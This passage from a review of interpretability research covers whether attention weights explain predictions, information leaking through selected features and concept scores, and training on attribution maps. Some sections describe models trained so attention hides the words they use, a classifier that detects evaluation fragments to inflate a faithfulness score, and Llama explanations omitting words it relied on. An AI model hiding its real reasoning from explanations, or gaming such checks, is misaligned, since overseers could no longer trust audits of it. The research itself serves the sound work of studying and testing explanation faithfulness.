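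Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing vectors, from the highest weight downwards, until the decision changed. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In each of the sixteen networks whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Some networks that weighed individual words kept their decision until most of the words had been removed, and a list of most of the words is a poor explanation even if its order is right.

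Here too the encoder mattered. Decisions changed sooner when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and much sooner when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. This fits the two-word example, because the vector for "film" cannot contain information about "awful" without an encoder.

### Weights that a network could learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network learns the component that produces its attention weights together with the rest of its parts. Jain and Wallace had removed that component and chosen new weights separately for each input. They had not shown that any network would produce such weights, and if none would, the weights could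 not mislead anyone who uses attention to explain a real network.

The search was also very likely to succeed. An average IMDb review has 179 words, each with its own weight, while the prediction is a single number. Requiring the weights to sum to one and give the right prediction still leaves 177 independent ways to vary them, as long as none becomes negative. Alternatives are scarce only in special cases. For example, if one word would add 5 to the score at full weight and every other word would add 0, a score of 4.5 requires a weight of exactly 0.9 on that word. The diabetes summaries may have been close to this case.

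Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran on some of the same classification datasets. The simplest was to train the network with equal weights on all words and measure how much its F1 fell. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. On two sets of news articles, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. If a network performs almost as well without learned attention weights, it is unsurprising that shuffling them has no effect, so they dropped both datasets. F1 fell more on the IMDb (0.902 to 0.879) and diabetes (0.775 to 0.706) datasets.

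They next trained the same network from eight random starting points to learn how much attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. The weights hardly varied on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short sentences from film reviews, but they varied a lot for patients without diabetes. This makes the strange weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients look less remarkable.

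Another test transferred the attention weights from the trained network to a much simpler one, which processes each word without access to its neighbours. If the weights identify useful words, they should help the simpler network too.

The remaining test answered their own objection to the earlier search. They trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible, by minimising

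(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on the attention. Such networks do exist. On IMDb, one of them reached an average distance of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original. On diabetes the same setting of λ produced a similar distance but cut F1 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on several datasets, though less so than the search on single inputs had suggested.

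They also gave the adversarial networks' weights to the simple network. Its F1 scores with each set of weights were:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
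| From the adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better than the ones the simple network learned for itself, so they are clearly not arbitrary. The adversarial weights were mostly worse than the original ones, and on two datasets worse than no guidance at all. (On anaemia, where they did well, they had also stayed closer to the originals.)

Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as support for attention as an explanation. It shows that ordinary training produces weights that favor useful words, but not that the BiLSTM used those words as the weights suggest. The BiLSTM had also processed the whole text before it set the weights, so the pattern of weights could itself convey its prediction.

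The IMDb column can also be read the opposite way. The adversarial BiLSTM scored 0.905, but its attention weights were nearly useless to a network that had only the words. The BiLSTM must have classified the reviews with information that its attention map did not reveal, presumably information that the encoder had spread across the text. The map would have misled an auditor who saw nothing else, even though the BiLSTM classified the reviews well.

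### Three questions under one title

The titles of these papers suggest a flat contradiction, but the two sides were largely answering different questions.

Attention has some causal role in these networks' predictions by design, but the size of that role varies. With equal attention weights, F1 was 0.069 lower for the diabetes network and 0.004 lower for one of the news networks. The shuffling experiments measured the size of this role for individual inputs. When shuffling the weights doesn't change the prediction, the value vectors are so similar, or the evidence so redundant, that the weighting hardly matters.

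Another question is whether the weights are the only possible explanation of a prediction. Jain and Wallace consider it a serious problem that very different weights can produce the same output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention provides an explanation and doesn't need to provide the only one. Both positions are reasonable, for different cases. If a review contains "dreadful" and "boring" and either would have been enough, a map that highlights "dreadful" is incomplete but true. In the two-word example, the alternative map highlights "film", which doesn't indicate whether the film was good. An auditor can accept the first kind of alternative, but the second shows that the map describes the vectors at the words' positions, not the words themselves.

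Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much information each of the vectors weighted by attention carries about the network's output. With a BiLSTM and the type of attention that Jain and Wallace mainly used, the vectors with the highest weights tended to be the most informative. The relationship broke down where the weights were close together, so a difference such as 0.12 versus 0.10 is weak evidence that one vector is more informative than the other.

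An audit depends on whether a reader can rely on the weights, and the answers to the other two questions do not settle this. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring model uses an applicant's gender and finds almost no attention on "she" and "her". This is good evidence that the model ignores gender only if a model that does use gender would rarely produce such a map. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models whose attention hid words that their predictions still depended on. So the auditor also needs to know how the model was trained, which the map can't show. For an ordinary network that was not trained to hide what it uses, the leave-one-out results give a rough idea of how far to trust attention. Attention does agree with those results, but only weakly, and the agreement is much stronger when the network has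 mixed little information between the words.

### Attention in large language models

The networks of 2019 mostly had one attention layer near the end. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has many layers, each with several attention heads that compute separate sets of weights. GPT-2, which is small by today's standards, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, giving 144 attention maps to choose from. By the upper layers, the vectors at different positions have also been mixed together many times, and such mixing caused the problem with the BiLSTM.

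*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists two methods that have become standard for transformers. Attention rollout averages each layer's matrix of attention weights with the identity matrix, to account for information that skips the layer, and multiplies the results across layers. It uses only the attention weights, so the problem in the two-word example occurs at every layer. The other extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers.

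A more direct repair is to include the value vectors. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of position i to the output o of an attention layer as

c_i = a_i × (|v_i| / |o|) × cos(v_i, o),

where |v_i| is the length of the value vector and the cosine measures how far it points in the same direction as o. The contributions sum to one, and a negative one means that the position pulls against the result.

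In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained only 5.5 per cent of the variance in these contributions. Much of the shortfall comes from the first token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Many heads give this token a lot of attention even though its value vector is short, a pattern called an attention sink. Without the first token, the figure rises to 44.9 per cent, and to 83.4 per cent when the weights are multiplied by the cosine.

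These percentages partly follow from the definition of c_i, since the weight and the cosine are two of its three factors. Removing tokens gives better evidence. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in four language models by several measures, set the value vectors of the top-ranked ones to zero and recorded how much worse the models became at predicting text. They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm if the ranking is good. Contributions gave the best ranking in both tests and raw attention the worst.

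Shrinking the sink's value vector to zero made the model's predictions worse, so the sink also has a function. The vector points slightly against those of the other tokens, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the sink cancels the small contributions that add up from many barely relevant tokens. High attention on the first token therefore affects the predictions but has little to do with what the first word means.

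Contributions describe the sum better than attention weights do, but they do not make the explanation unique. In the two-word example, the contributions are 0.90 for "awful" and 0.10 for "film". Swapping the attention weights swaps the contributions without changing the prediction.

### Intervening on language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the causal role of attention in four language models with up to about three billion parameters. They added a constant to the raw attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head. This raised attention on those tokens by 16 to 24 per cent, but prediction did not improve overall. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant gain. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse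 at longer ones, and the larger Llama model seemed to get worse.

Inserting extra commas between clauses hurt GPT-2's and OPT's predictions less than inserting random words did, especially when the target word was 40 to 80 tokens away. Dangal and Shakya infer that such tokens help because of what the network computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive.

The experiment is blunt because it applies the same push in every head, which could help in some and hurt in others. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and they ran each Llama model with only two random seeds. The result is evidence against using average attention as a measure of what matters, but it is weak evidence about any particular head.

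*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines individual positions in a transformer trained on number theory, whose inputs are numbers indexed by 1, 2, 3 and so on. The study used activation patching, which replaces activations at one position with those from another input and measures the effect on the output. The position for the prime 31 had the largest effect but received less than 0.01 of the attention in the reported head. The position for 11 was one of the two most attended but was not among the ten with the largest effects. Attention weights were an accurate guide to the broad pattern that prime positions matter, but not to which primes matter most.

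For a reasoning model, the natural unit of analysis is a sentence in the chain of thought. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter model. To measure each sentence's influence, they had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compared the results. They also identified "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have more influence on what followed, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22.

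Bogdan and colleagues say that attention weights do not measure causality, so they also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the later text changed. The changes correlated with the resampling results at 0.20, or 0.34 between sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that blocking leaves out. Still, the correlations are too low to treat the two causal measures as interchangeable.

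In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) removed reasoning steps from the text instead of blocking attention to them. On one set of school mathematics problems, their attributions scored up to 15 to 30 per cent better than the blocking method's on how faithfully they matched the model's behaviour. The two methods also measure the effect on later steps differently, so the gain may not come from removal alone.

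### Calibrating attention against removals

Reading attention weights is easier than running removal experiments, so it would be useful to know when the weights can replace the experiments. One approach is to trust each head's attention only as far as an experiment supports it. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) multiplies a token's attention weight by the length of its value vector and by the measured effect of patching the whole head. Patching shows that the head matters, but the division of credit among the tokens still depends on attention.

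In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) also calibrate the tokens. For each of 2,000 examples, they blocked a random half of the text 32 times and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed. They fitted one coefficient per attention head so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention to a passage predicts the effect of blocking it. After these 64,000 runs, attributing a new answer takes less compute than a single forward pass.

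Averaging attention over all heads worked poorly for some models, notably Phi-3.5-mini. Weighting the heads by fitted coefficients did about as well as running many new removals for each answer, and it still worked when the coefficients came from a general collection of examples rather than the task at hand. Because the coefficients were both trained and tested on the effects of blocking text, these results alone might only show that the fit succeeded. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested an outcome they had not fitted. They used the scores to discard irrelevant passages before the model answered a question, and the answers improved more than they did with averaged attention.

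A reader can rely on attention weights in a language model once someone has checked them against interventions on that model. They might not stay reliable after further training, especially if a developer penalised the attention weights, because the model could then learn to pass the same information through heads with small attention weights.

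## Explanations that leak the answer to the predictor

Information about a word with a low attention weight can still reach the prediction by another route. Some designs prevent this by having one part of the model select a few words or pixels and a second part make the prediction from those alone. In a related design, the second part receives only scores for named concepts, such as "bone spur" for an X-ray. In both designs, the explanation is the predictor's whole input, so it seems guaranteed to be faithful.

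The guarantee is incomplete because the part of the model that produces the explanation receives the whole input. It can compute the answer and pass it to the predictor through the choice of words or the decimals of a score, where a human reader won't notice it.

### Predicting from a few selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a model of this kind on beer reviews, whose writers had rated aspects such as appearance, smell and palate separately. A selector network reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of being shown. A program draws a selection from these probabilities and passes it to a predictor network, which estimates the rating. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise the average of

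(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (breaks in the selection),

where a break is a switch between a selected and an unselected word. The second term keeps the explanation short, and the third favours whole phrases. Nobody marks the right words in advance. Lei and colleagues describe the method as a type of attention, but here an unselected word doesn't reach the predictor at all.

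Annotators had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect in 994 of the reviews. Of the words the model selected for appearance, 96 per cent came from sentences marked as being about appearance, compared with 81 per cent for an attention model. For palate, the figures were 80 and 65 per cent.

Suppose the model gives a beer five stars for appearance and shows the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The predictor never received the sentence about the smell, so it can't have used that sentence in its calculation. Checking this doesn't require deleting words one at a time. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) argues that trustworthy models need this kind of link between explanation and prediction, which it calls explanatory alignment.

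### A pixel for each animal

Suppose a selector has to explain photographs of cats and dogs by showing a single pixel from each. It could show the top-left pixel for every cat and the bottom-right pixel for every dog. A predictor trained alongside it would soon classify every photograph correctly by checking which corner is visible. The pixels themselves contain no evidence of either animal, and both might be the same shade of grey. The selector used evidence from elsewhere in the photograph, perhaps the ears, and left it out of the explanation.

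Researchers call this encoding because the explanation conveys the answer through which parts of the input it selects, not through what those parts contain. The predictor used only one pixel, but the model as a whole classified the animal by its ears. An auditor couldn't tell from the pixel whether the model relied on the sofa in the background.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that joint training favours such codes. Their theorem assumes that the input determines the class exactly, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the training objective penalises longer selections. The best solution then shows at most one feature per input, because training can assign a different feature to each class, and showing that feature is enough for the predictor to get the class right. Showing more features would only increase the penalty,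 so the penalty that designers add to keep explanations readable also favours the code.

An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, but there are only ten possible digits. The choice of a single pixel can therefore convey the model's uncertainty as well as its answer, because each pixel can stand for a different set of probabilities for the ten digits. When Jethani and colleagues limited L2X, an existing selection method, to one pixel per image, it classified 96.0 per cent of the images correctly.

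Training doesn't always reach the best possible solution. Lei and colleagues' model mostly selected words from the right sentences, so it had not learned a code like this one, although its choice of words within those sentences could still have passed extra information to the predictor.

Joint training also tends to produce explanations that leave out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide. If the blood test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to pass to the predictor, and the predictor can use the type of image to determine how to interpret it. Troponin then affects every prediction without appearing in any explanation.

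### A predictor that has never learned the code

A code works only if the predictor has learned it. Jethani and colleagues therefore score explanations with a separate network, EVAL-X, that has never seen the selector's choices. During its training, a program hides each feature with a probability of one half, regardless of what the input contains. Which features are visible then carries no information about the class, so the network can learn only

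p(y | x_R),

the probability of class y given the values of the visible features R. For the top-left pixel of a photograph, a well-trained EVAL-X would put the probability of a cat at about 0.5.

REAL-X, from the same researchers, builds this idea into the explanation method. It trains its predictor only on random selections of features, and trains its selector to choose features that give good results with that predictor. Because the selector's choices never update the predictor, the predictor can't learn to infer the answer from which features were chosen.

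Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X on MNIST with L2X, with a similar method called INVASE, and with BASE-X, a jointly trained control that otherwise copies REAL-X's training procedure:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The BASE-X result is the most informative because it suggests that joint training, rather than some detail of the optimiser, caused the problem. For the digits 1 and 7, BASE-X often showed very few pixels or none, and even an empty selection can encode the answer.

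The researchers also used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Every method was at least 73 per cent accurate with its own predictor, but the three jointly trained methods were only 52 to 54 per cent accurate with EVAL-X, little better than guessing. Two radiologists then examined the selections for 50 X-rays and ranked the four methods by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose the condition. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. Radiologists are a good check on encoding because, like EVAL-X, they haven't learned the code. Their ranking shows that REAL-X selected useful parts of the image, but it doesn't show that a model diagnoses the condition the way they do.

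On artificial data in which one feature determined which of the others mattered, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the other methods did so in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. But it also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X did.

EVAL-X is a trained network, so it can be wrong. Its training images each show about half of their pixels, so it is almost never trained on a single pixel by itself, which is the input it has to score for L2X. Jethani and colleagues compared it with separate networks trained for each subset of features and got similar scores. Training a new network on the explanations is another option, but that network could learn the code from them. *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes the same objection to retrained evaluators, which may give high scores to methods that encode the label in the locations of the removed features.

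### When a selection carries more than its contents

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let x_v be the values of a set of features v, and let E_v be 1 if the explanation selects exactly that set and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

p(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v = a).

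In other words, knowing that the explanation selected these features changes the probability of the label beyond what their values imply. In the animal example, the probability of a cat is 0.5 when the top-left pixel is grey, but rises to 1 if the explanation also selected that pixel. An explanation that always shows the same features can't be encoding, because its selection adds no information about the label.

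The definition also covers the troponin case. Suppose a, b and c are fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, the label equals b with the same probability. An explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. When the explanation shows a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. Given only that a = 1, the probability is 0.7, because half the time the label depends on b. The difference comes from c, which the explanation uses but does not show.

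Puli and colleagues use this example to show a weakness in EVAL-X. They score an explanation by the average log probability that EVAL-X gives to the true label, so scores closer to zero are better. With a perfect evaluator, showing c together with the coin it points to would score −0.33, the best possible result. The encoding explanation would score −0.44, and an explanation that always shows a would score −0.61. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible score is never encoding. But designers usually want short explanations, and if an explanation may show only one coin, the encoding explanation scores better than the one that always shows a, which conceals nothing.

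REAL-X also has this weakness. Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches. Two were photographs of animals, and the colour of a third determined which animal gave the label. When REAL-X could show only one patch, it always showed the relevant animal rather than the colour. In the earlier experiments, where it could show more, it had reliably selected features that, like the colour, determine which other features matter.

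Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score that grows with the amount of information the selection adds about the label. On the four-patch images, the penalty lowered the score of an explanation that showed only the relevant animal from −0.41 to −0.87, while the score of one that always showed the same patch stayed at −0.61. Estimating the penalty requires training another network, which can also be wrong.

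They then applied STRIPE-X to explanations from the language model Llama 3. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another, and some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt asked Llama to judge the film's reception and list all the words it had relied on. When the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", Llama listed only "hollow". When the review also said to reverse the adjectives, Llama listed "resplendent" instead. In more than 70 per cent of cases, Llama listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied to it. Nobody had trained Llama together with a predictor on this task, so an explanation can be encoding even without joint training.

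### Film reviews that pass the test

Text offers more ways to hide a label than a single pixel. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes explanations of film reviews that carried the label and that EVAL-X mostly failed to flag. A classifier first predicts whether a review is positive or negative. A program then takes that label and picks the words in the review that are most typical of it. It ranks words by how much more often they occur in training reviews with that label than in the rest. The program has no other access to the classifier, so its choice of words can't reveal how the classifier reached its prediction.

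The classifier was 92.5 per cent accurate. EVAL-X was 61.5 per cent accurate when given one selected word, 83.7 per cent with ten words, and 92.4 per cent with a hundred. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than ten points from the classifier's accuracy as detection, so EVAL-X detected the explanations of one and five words but not those of ten or more.

Another method exploits EVAL-X directly. Someone with a copy of EVAL-X can search a review for a single word that makes it return the desired label, and EVAL-X's accuracy then matches the classifier's exactly. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without a copy. They trained four imitations of EVAL-X on the same data and let them vote, and the resulting explanations passed when they had about 50 words or more.

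These results don't contradict the proof by Puli and colleagues. The proof concerns the exact probabilities from a perfect evaluator, whereas accuracy scores a word that makes "negative" 60 per cent likely the same as one that makes it certain. The selected words are also evidence, since "dreadful" does suggest a negative verdict and EVAL-X correctly treats it that way. But a long review tends to contain some words typical of each verdict, so a program can usually find support for whichever label it starts from.

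EVAL-X therefore remains useful mainly for catching crude codes. If the evaluator is accurate, a low score is good evidence of encoding, because the visible features don't support the label well enough to explain the predictor's success. A high score shows that the features do support the label, but not that they are why the predictor chose it. The score is even weaker evidence if the words were selected to raise it.

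Hsia and colleagues also manipulated an older measure, comprehensiveness, which is the drop in a model's confidence when the words in the explanation are removed. They added a component to a film-review classifier that detects whether the input is a whole review or a fragment produced by such a test, and sets the confidence on fragments to whatever improves the score. The predictions and explanations for whole reviews did not change, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based explanations and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. The new score for random words was higher than any method had scored without the added component.

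### Concept scores with room for a code

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that describe an input in human terms before making a prediction. One graded knee arthritis from ten clinical features of an X-ray, such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. A doctor who disagrees with the network about a bone spur can change the bone-spur score and see how the grade changes.

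They trained these models in several ways. In the independent version, the final predictor learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, it learns from the scores of a finished concept network. In the joint version, both parts learn together by minimising

(error on the task) + λ × (error on the concepts).

Sequential and joint training pass on soft scores, real numbers that reflect how strongly the network predicts a concept, rather than a yes or no. On the bird data, the species error was 24.0 per cent for the independent version, 24.3 for the sequential, 19.9 for the joint and 17.5 for an ordinary network without concepts.

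A soft score can carry much more information than whether its concept is present. If two species both have black wings, the network might give one a score of 0.93 for "black wings" and the other 0.97. A person would take both scores to mean black wings, but the final predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. If a user corrects the 0.93 to 1, that information is lost and the prediction may get worse, even though the correction was right.

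Concept accuracy doesn't reveal this leakage, because both scores count as a correct yes. In the bird experiment, Koh and colleagues set λ to only 0.01, yet the joint version had a slightly lower concept error than the others, 3.1 per cent against 3.4. Its advantage in naming species may come partly from leaked information, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of better concept estimates.

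*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) measured leakage more directly, using artificial datasets whose concepts contain no information about the label. A model that predicts only from the concepts should be about 50 per cent accurate on these datasets. With soft scores, accuracy was high, which must be due to leakage. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent.

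Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as a 60 per cent chance that a bone spur is present. To keep some of that uncertainty, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* recommends repeating the concept prediction with random parts of the network switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the rounded results. Averaging the soft scores without rounding gave higher accuracy on every dataset, which suggests that the soft scores still leaked information about the answer.

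Papers disagree on whether rounding concept scores to yes or no fully prevents leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that rounded concepts cannot leak, by definition, when the network learns them independently of the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) attributes the failures it observed to soft scores but warns that any form of concept may leak. If the final task influences how the network learns the concepts, yes-or-no answers can also encode the label, and eight of them are enough to give each of 200 species its own code. If the network learns the concepts separately, training does not reward such a code, but the network's mistakes may still happen to correlate with the label.

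*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* uses mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another, to measure leakage in models with soft scores. If the learned score for "black wings" reveals more about the species than the true label does, the excess is leakage about the task. If the score reveals more about the shape of the beak than the true label does, the excess is leakage between concepts.

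*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the flaw to the training objective. Standard training requires the network to predict each concept from one part of its internal representation, but lets that part contain other information. The proposed "minimal" models also require the concept to predict its part of the representation, which penalizes any additional information.

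A concept can also be mislabelled without any leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc explanation methods to concept scores and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Such methods are an uncertain guide, but the finding is plausible because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as black-winged. A network could therefore do well by recognising the species first and inferring the attributes from it, even for a crow whose wings are outside the picture. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that networks can learn to use the right parts of an image if the data make the link clear, for instance because the concepts don't always occur together.

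The pressure to leak information through a concept layer would probably be stronger in language models, because they have to choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and a list of named concepts will rarely settle that choice. Training therefore strongly rewards passing the missing information through the concept scores, or through any other path the designers leave open.

### Reading an explanation with a fixed formula

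Many of these codes work only if the predictor can learn them. Selbæk and Hammer's September 2026 proposal, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoids this learning by using a fixed formula to turn an explanation into a predictor. It then measures how well that predictor reproduces the original model's outputs on new data.

Suppose the explanation of a house-price model consists of one curve per feature, showing for example how the price rises with floor area. To predict the price of a new house, the formula reads each curve at that house's value and adds the readings:

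g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + ... + c_p(x_p).

Only the constant is fitted to data. A trained reader could recover information that the explanation doesn't contain, so the reader's accuracy would depend partly on its own ability.

Selbæk and Hammer tested the method on 13 real datasets with four types of model. They scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always returns the average. SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, scored 0.798. Partial dependence, which plots the average prediction as one feature varies, scored 0.702. When they shuffled the values along each curve, the scores fell to −0.416 and −0.654, so the scores depend on what the explanation contains. Two established measures, complexity and sparseness, gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones.

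A fixed formula can also bypass the explanation by accident. SHAP's scores for an input always add up to the model's output minus its average output. A formula that predicts the output at a new point by averaging these totals over nearby points is in effect averaging the model's own outputs. Made-up scores with the same totals would predict equally well.

Selbæk and Hammer also built curves directly from the model's predictions, without any explanation method. In a version of the test that rescales each curve to fit, these curves scored 0.781 on average, compared with 0.823 for SHAP. Much of a high score can therefore be achieved using only the model's inputs and outputs. A high score shows that the explanation predicts what the model does on similar data, which is weaker than showing how the model does it.

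The formula also misses effects that depend on two features together. In the three-coin example, the curve for c would be flat, because c determines which of the other coins matters but doesn't make either label more likely.

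## Training a model on its own attribution maps

If an attribution map shows that a network diagnoses tumours from the hospital's stamp, its developers can try to correct this by recomputing the map throughout training and penalising the network whenever the map highlights the stamp. As with a penalty based on a probe, the network may then stop using the stamp, or it may keep using it in a way that the map doesn't reveal.

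Researchers usually study this kind of training with planted shortcuts, which are features they add to the training data that predict the label but have nothing to do with the task. They can then test whether the network still answers correctly on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

### Penalising gradients in irrelevant regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from training data in which a person has marked the parts of each input that should not matter. Let A_nd be 1 if feature d of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Let y_nk be 1 if class k is the right one for that example and 0 otherwise, and let p_nk be the network's probability for class k. Training minimises

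−Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²,

where the θ_i are the network's weights. The part before λ₁ is the usual error on the task, and the part after λ₂ keeps the weights small. The λ₁ term is the new one. It takes the gradient map of the log-probabilities, keeps only the marked features and squares them, so it is large when a slight change to an irrelevant pixel would change the prediction.

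Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant regions rather than enlarge them in relevant ones. Important pixels can also have small gradients, and nobody knows in advance how large their gradients should be.

Ross and colleagues' main test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images (255 for a 0, 230 for a 1 and so on) but is random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6 per cent accurate on the training images but 55 per cent on the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same as for a network trained and tested on digits without squares.

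The recovered accuracy, unlike the small gradients that the penalty produced directly, is good evidence that the network had stopped relying on the squares.

λ₁ is hard to choose because a network that uses the shortcut will score better on validation data containing the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the task error. If the penalty is much larger than the task error, the network does no better than guessing.

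### Successors to the gradient penalty

The gradient penalty requires a marked region of the image, but some shortcuts, such as colour, aren't confined to one. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. An ordinary network got 0.2 per cent of the test images right, far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, because the colours now pointed to the wrong digits. A network trained with the gradient penalty also got 0.2 per cent right.

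Their own method, CDEP, penalises a different kind of attribution. It splits the network's raw class scores, layer by layer, into a part β that comes from a chosen group of features S and a remainder. The penalty is

λ Σ_i Σ_S |β(x_i,S) − target_i,S|,

where the target is usually zero. A single pixel carries colour but not shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels. Accuracy rose to 31.0 per cent, which is a real change in the network but a long way from a cure. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut does have a region, the two penalties did about equally well (99.0 per cent for gradients and 97.2 for CDEP, up from 60.1).

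CDEP also works on text. When the words "he" and "she" indicated whether a film review in the training data was positive or negative, CDEP raised accuracy on test sentences containing those pronouns from 64.2 to 78.0 per cent.

The gains were smaller on a real shortcut. In a widely used collection of skin photographs, about half of the harmless lesions appear with a coloured patch and none of the cancers do. Rieger and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, which summarises accuracy over all thresholds, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89, while training without the patch photographs raised it to 0.88. The gradient penalty lowered it to 0.75, although memory limits left little room to tune that method.

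Saliency guided training, from Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, has another aim. It tries to make maps less noisy and needs no marks from a person. For each image x, a program replaces the features with the smallest gradients by random values, giving a copy x̃, and training minimises

(error on the task) + λ × D_KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)),

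where D_KL measures how far apart the network's predictions for the two versions are. The network learns to ignore features that already had small gradients. For film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.200 to 0.240. Sufficiency, the confidence lost when the network receives only the highlighted words, improved from 0.042 to 0.013. That second result is partly built in, since the training objective also rewards the network for keeping its prediction when the unhighlighted words disappear.

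This procedure does not discourage shortcuts. If the network relies on a hospital stamp, the stamp will tend to have large gradients, so the program will leave it in place while scrambling the rest of the image. Ismail and colleagues' method may therefore be good for making a shortcut easier to see, but not for removing it.

### A different map from the same predictions

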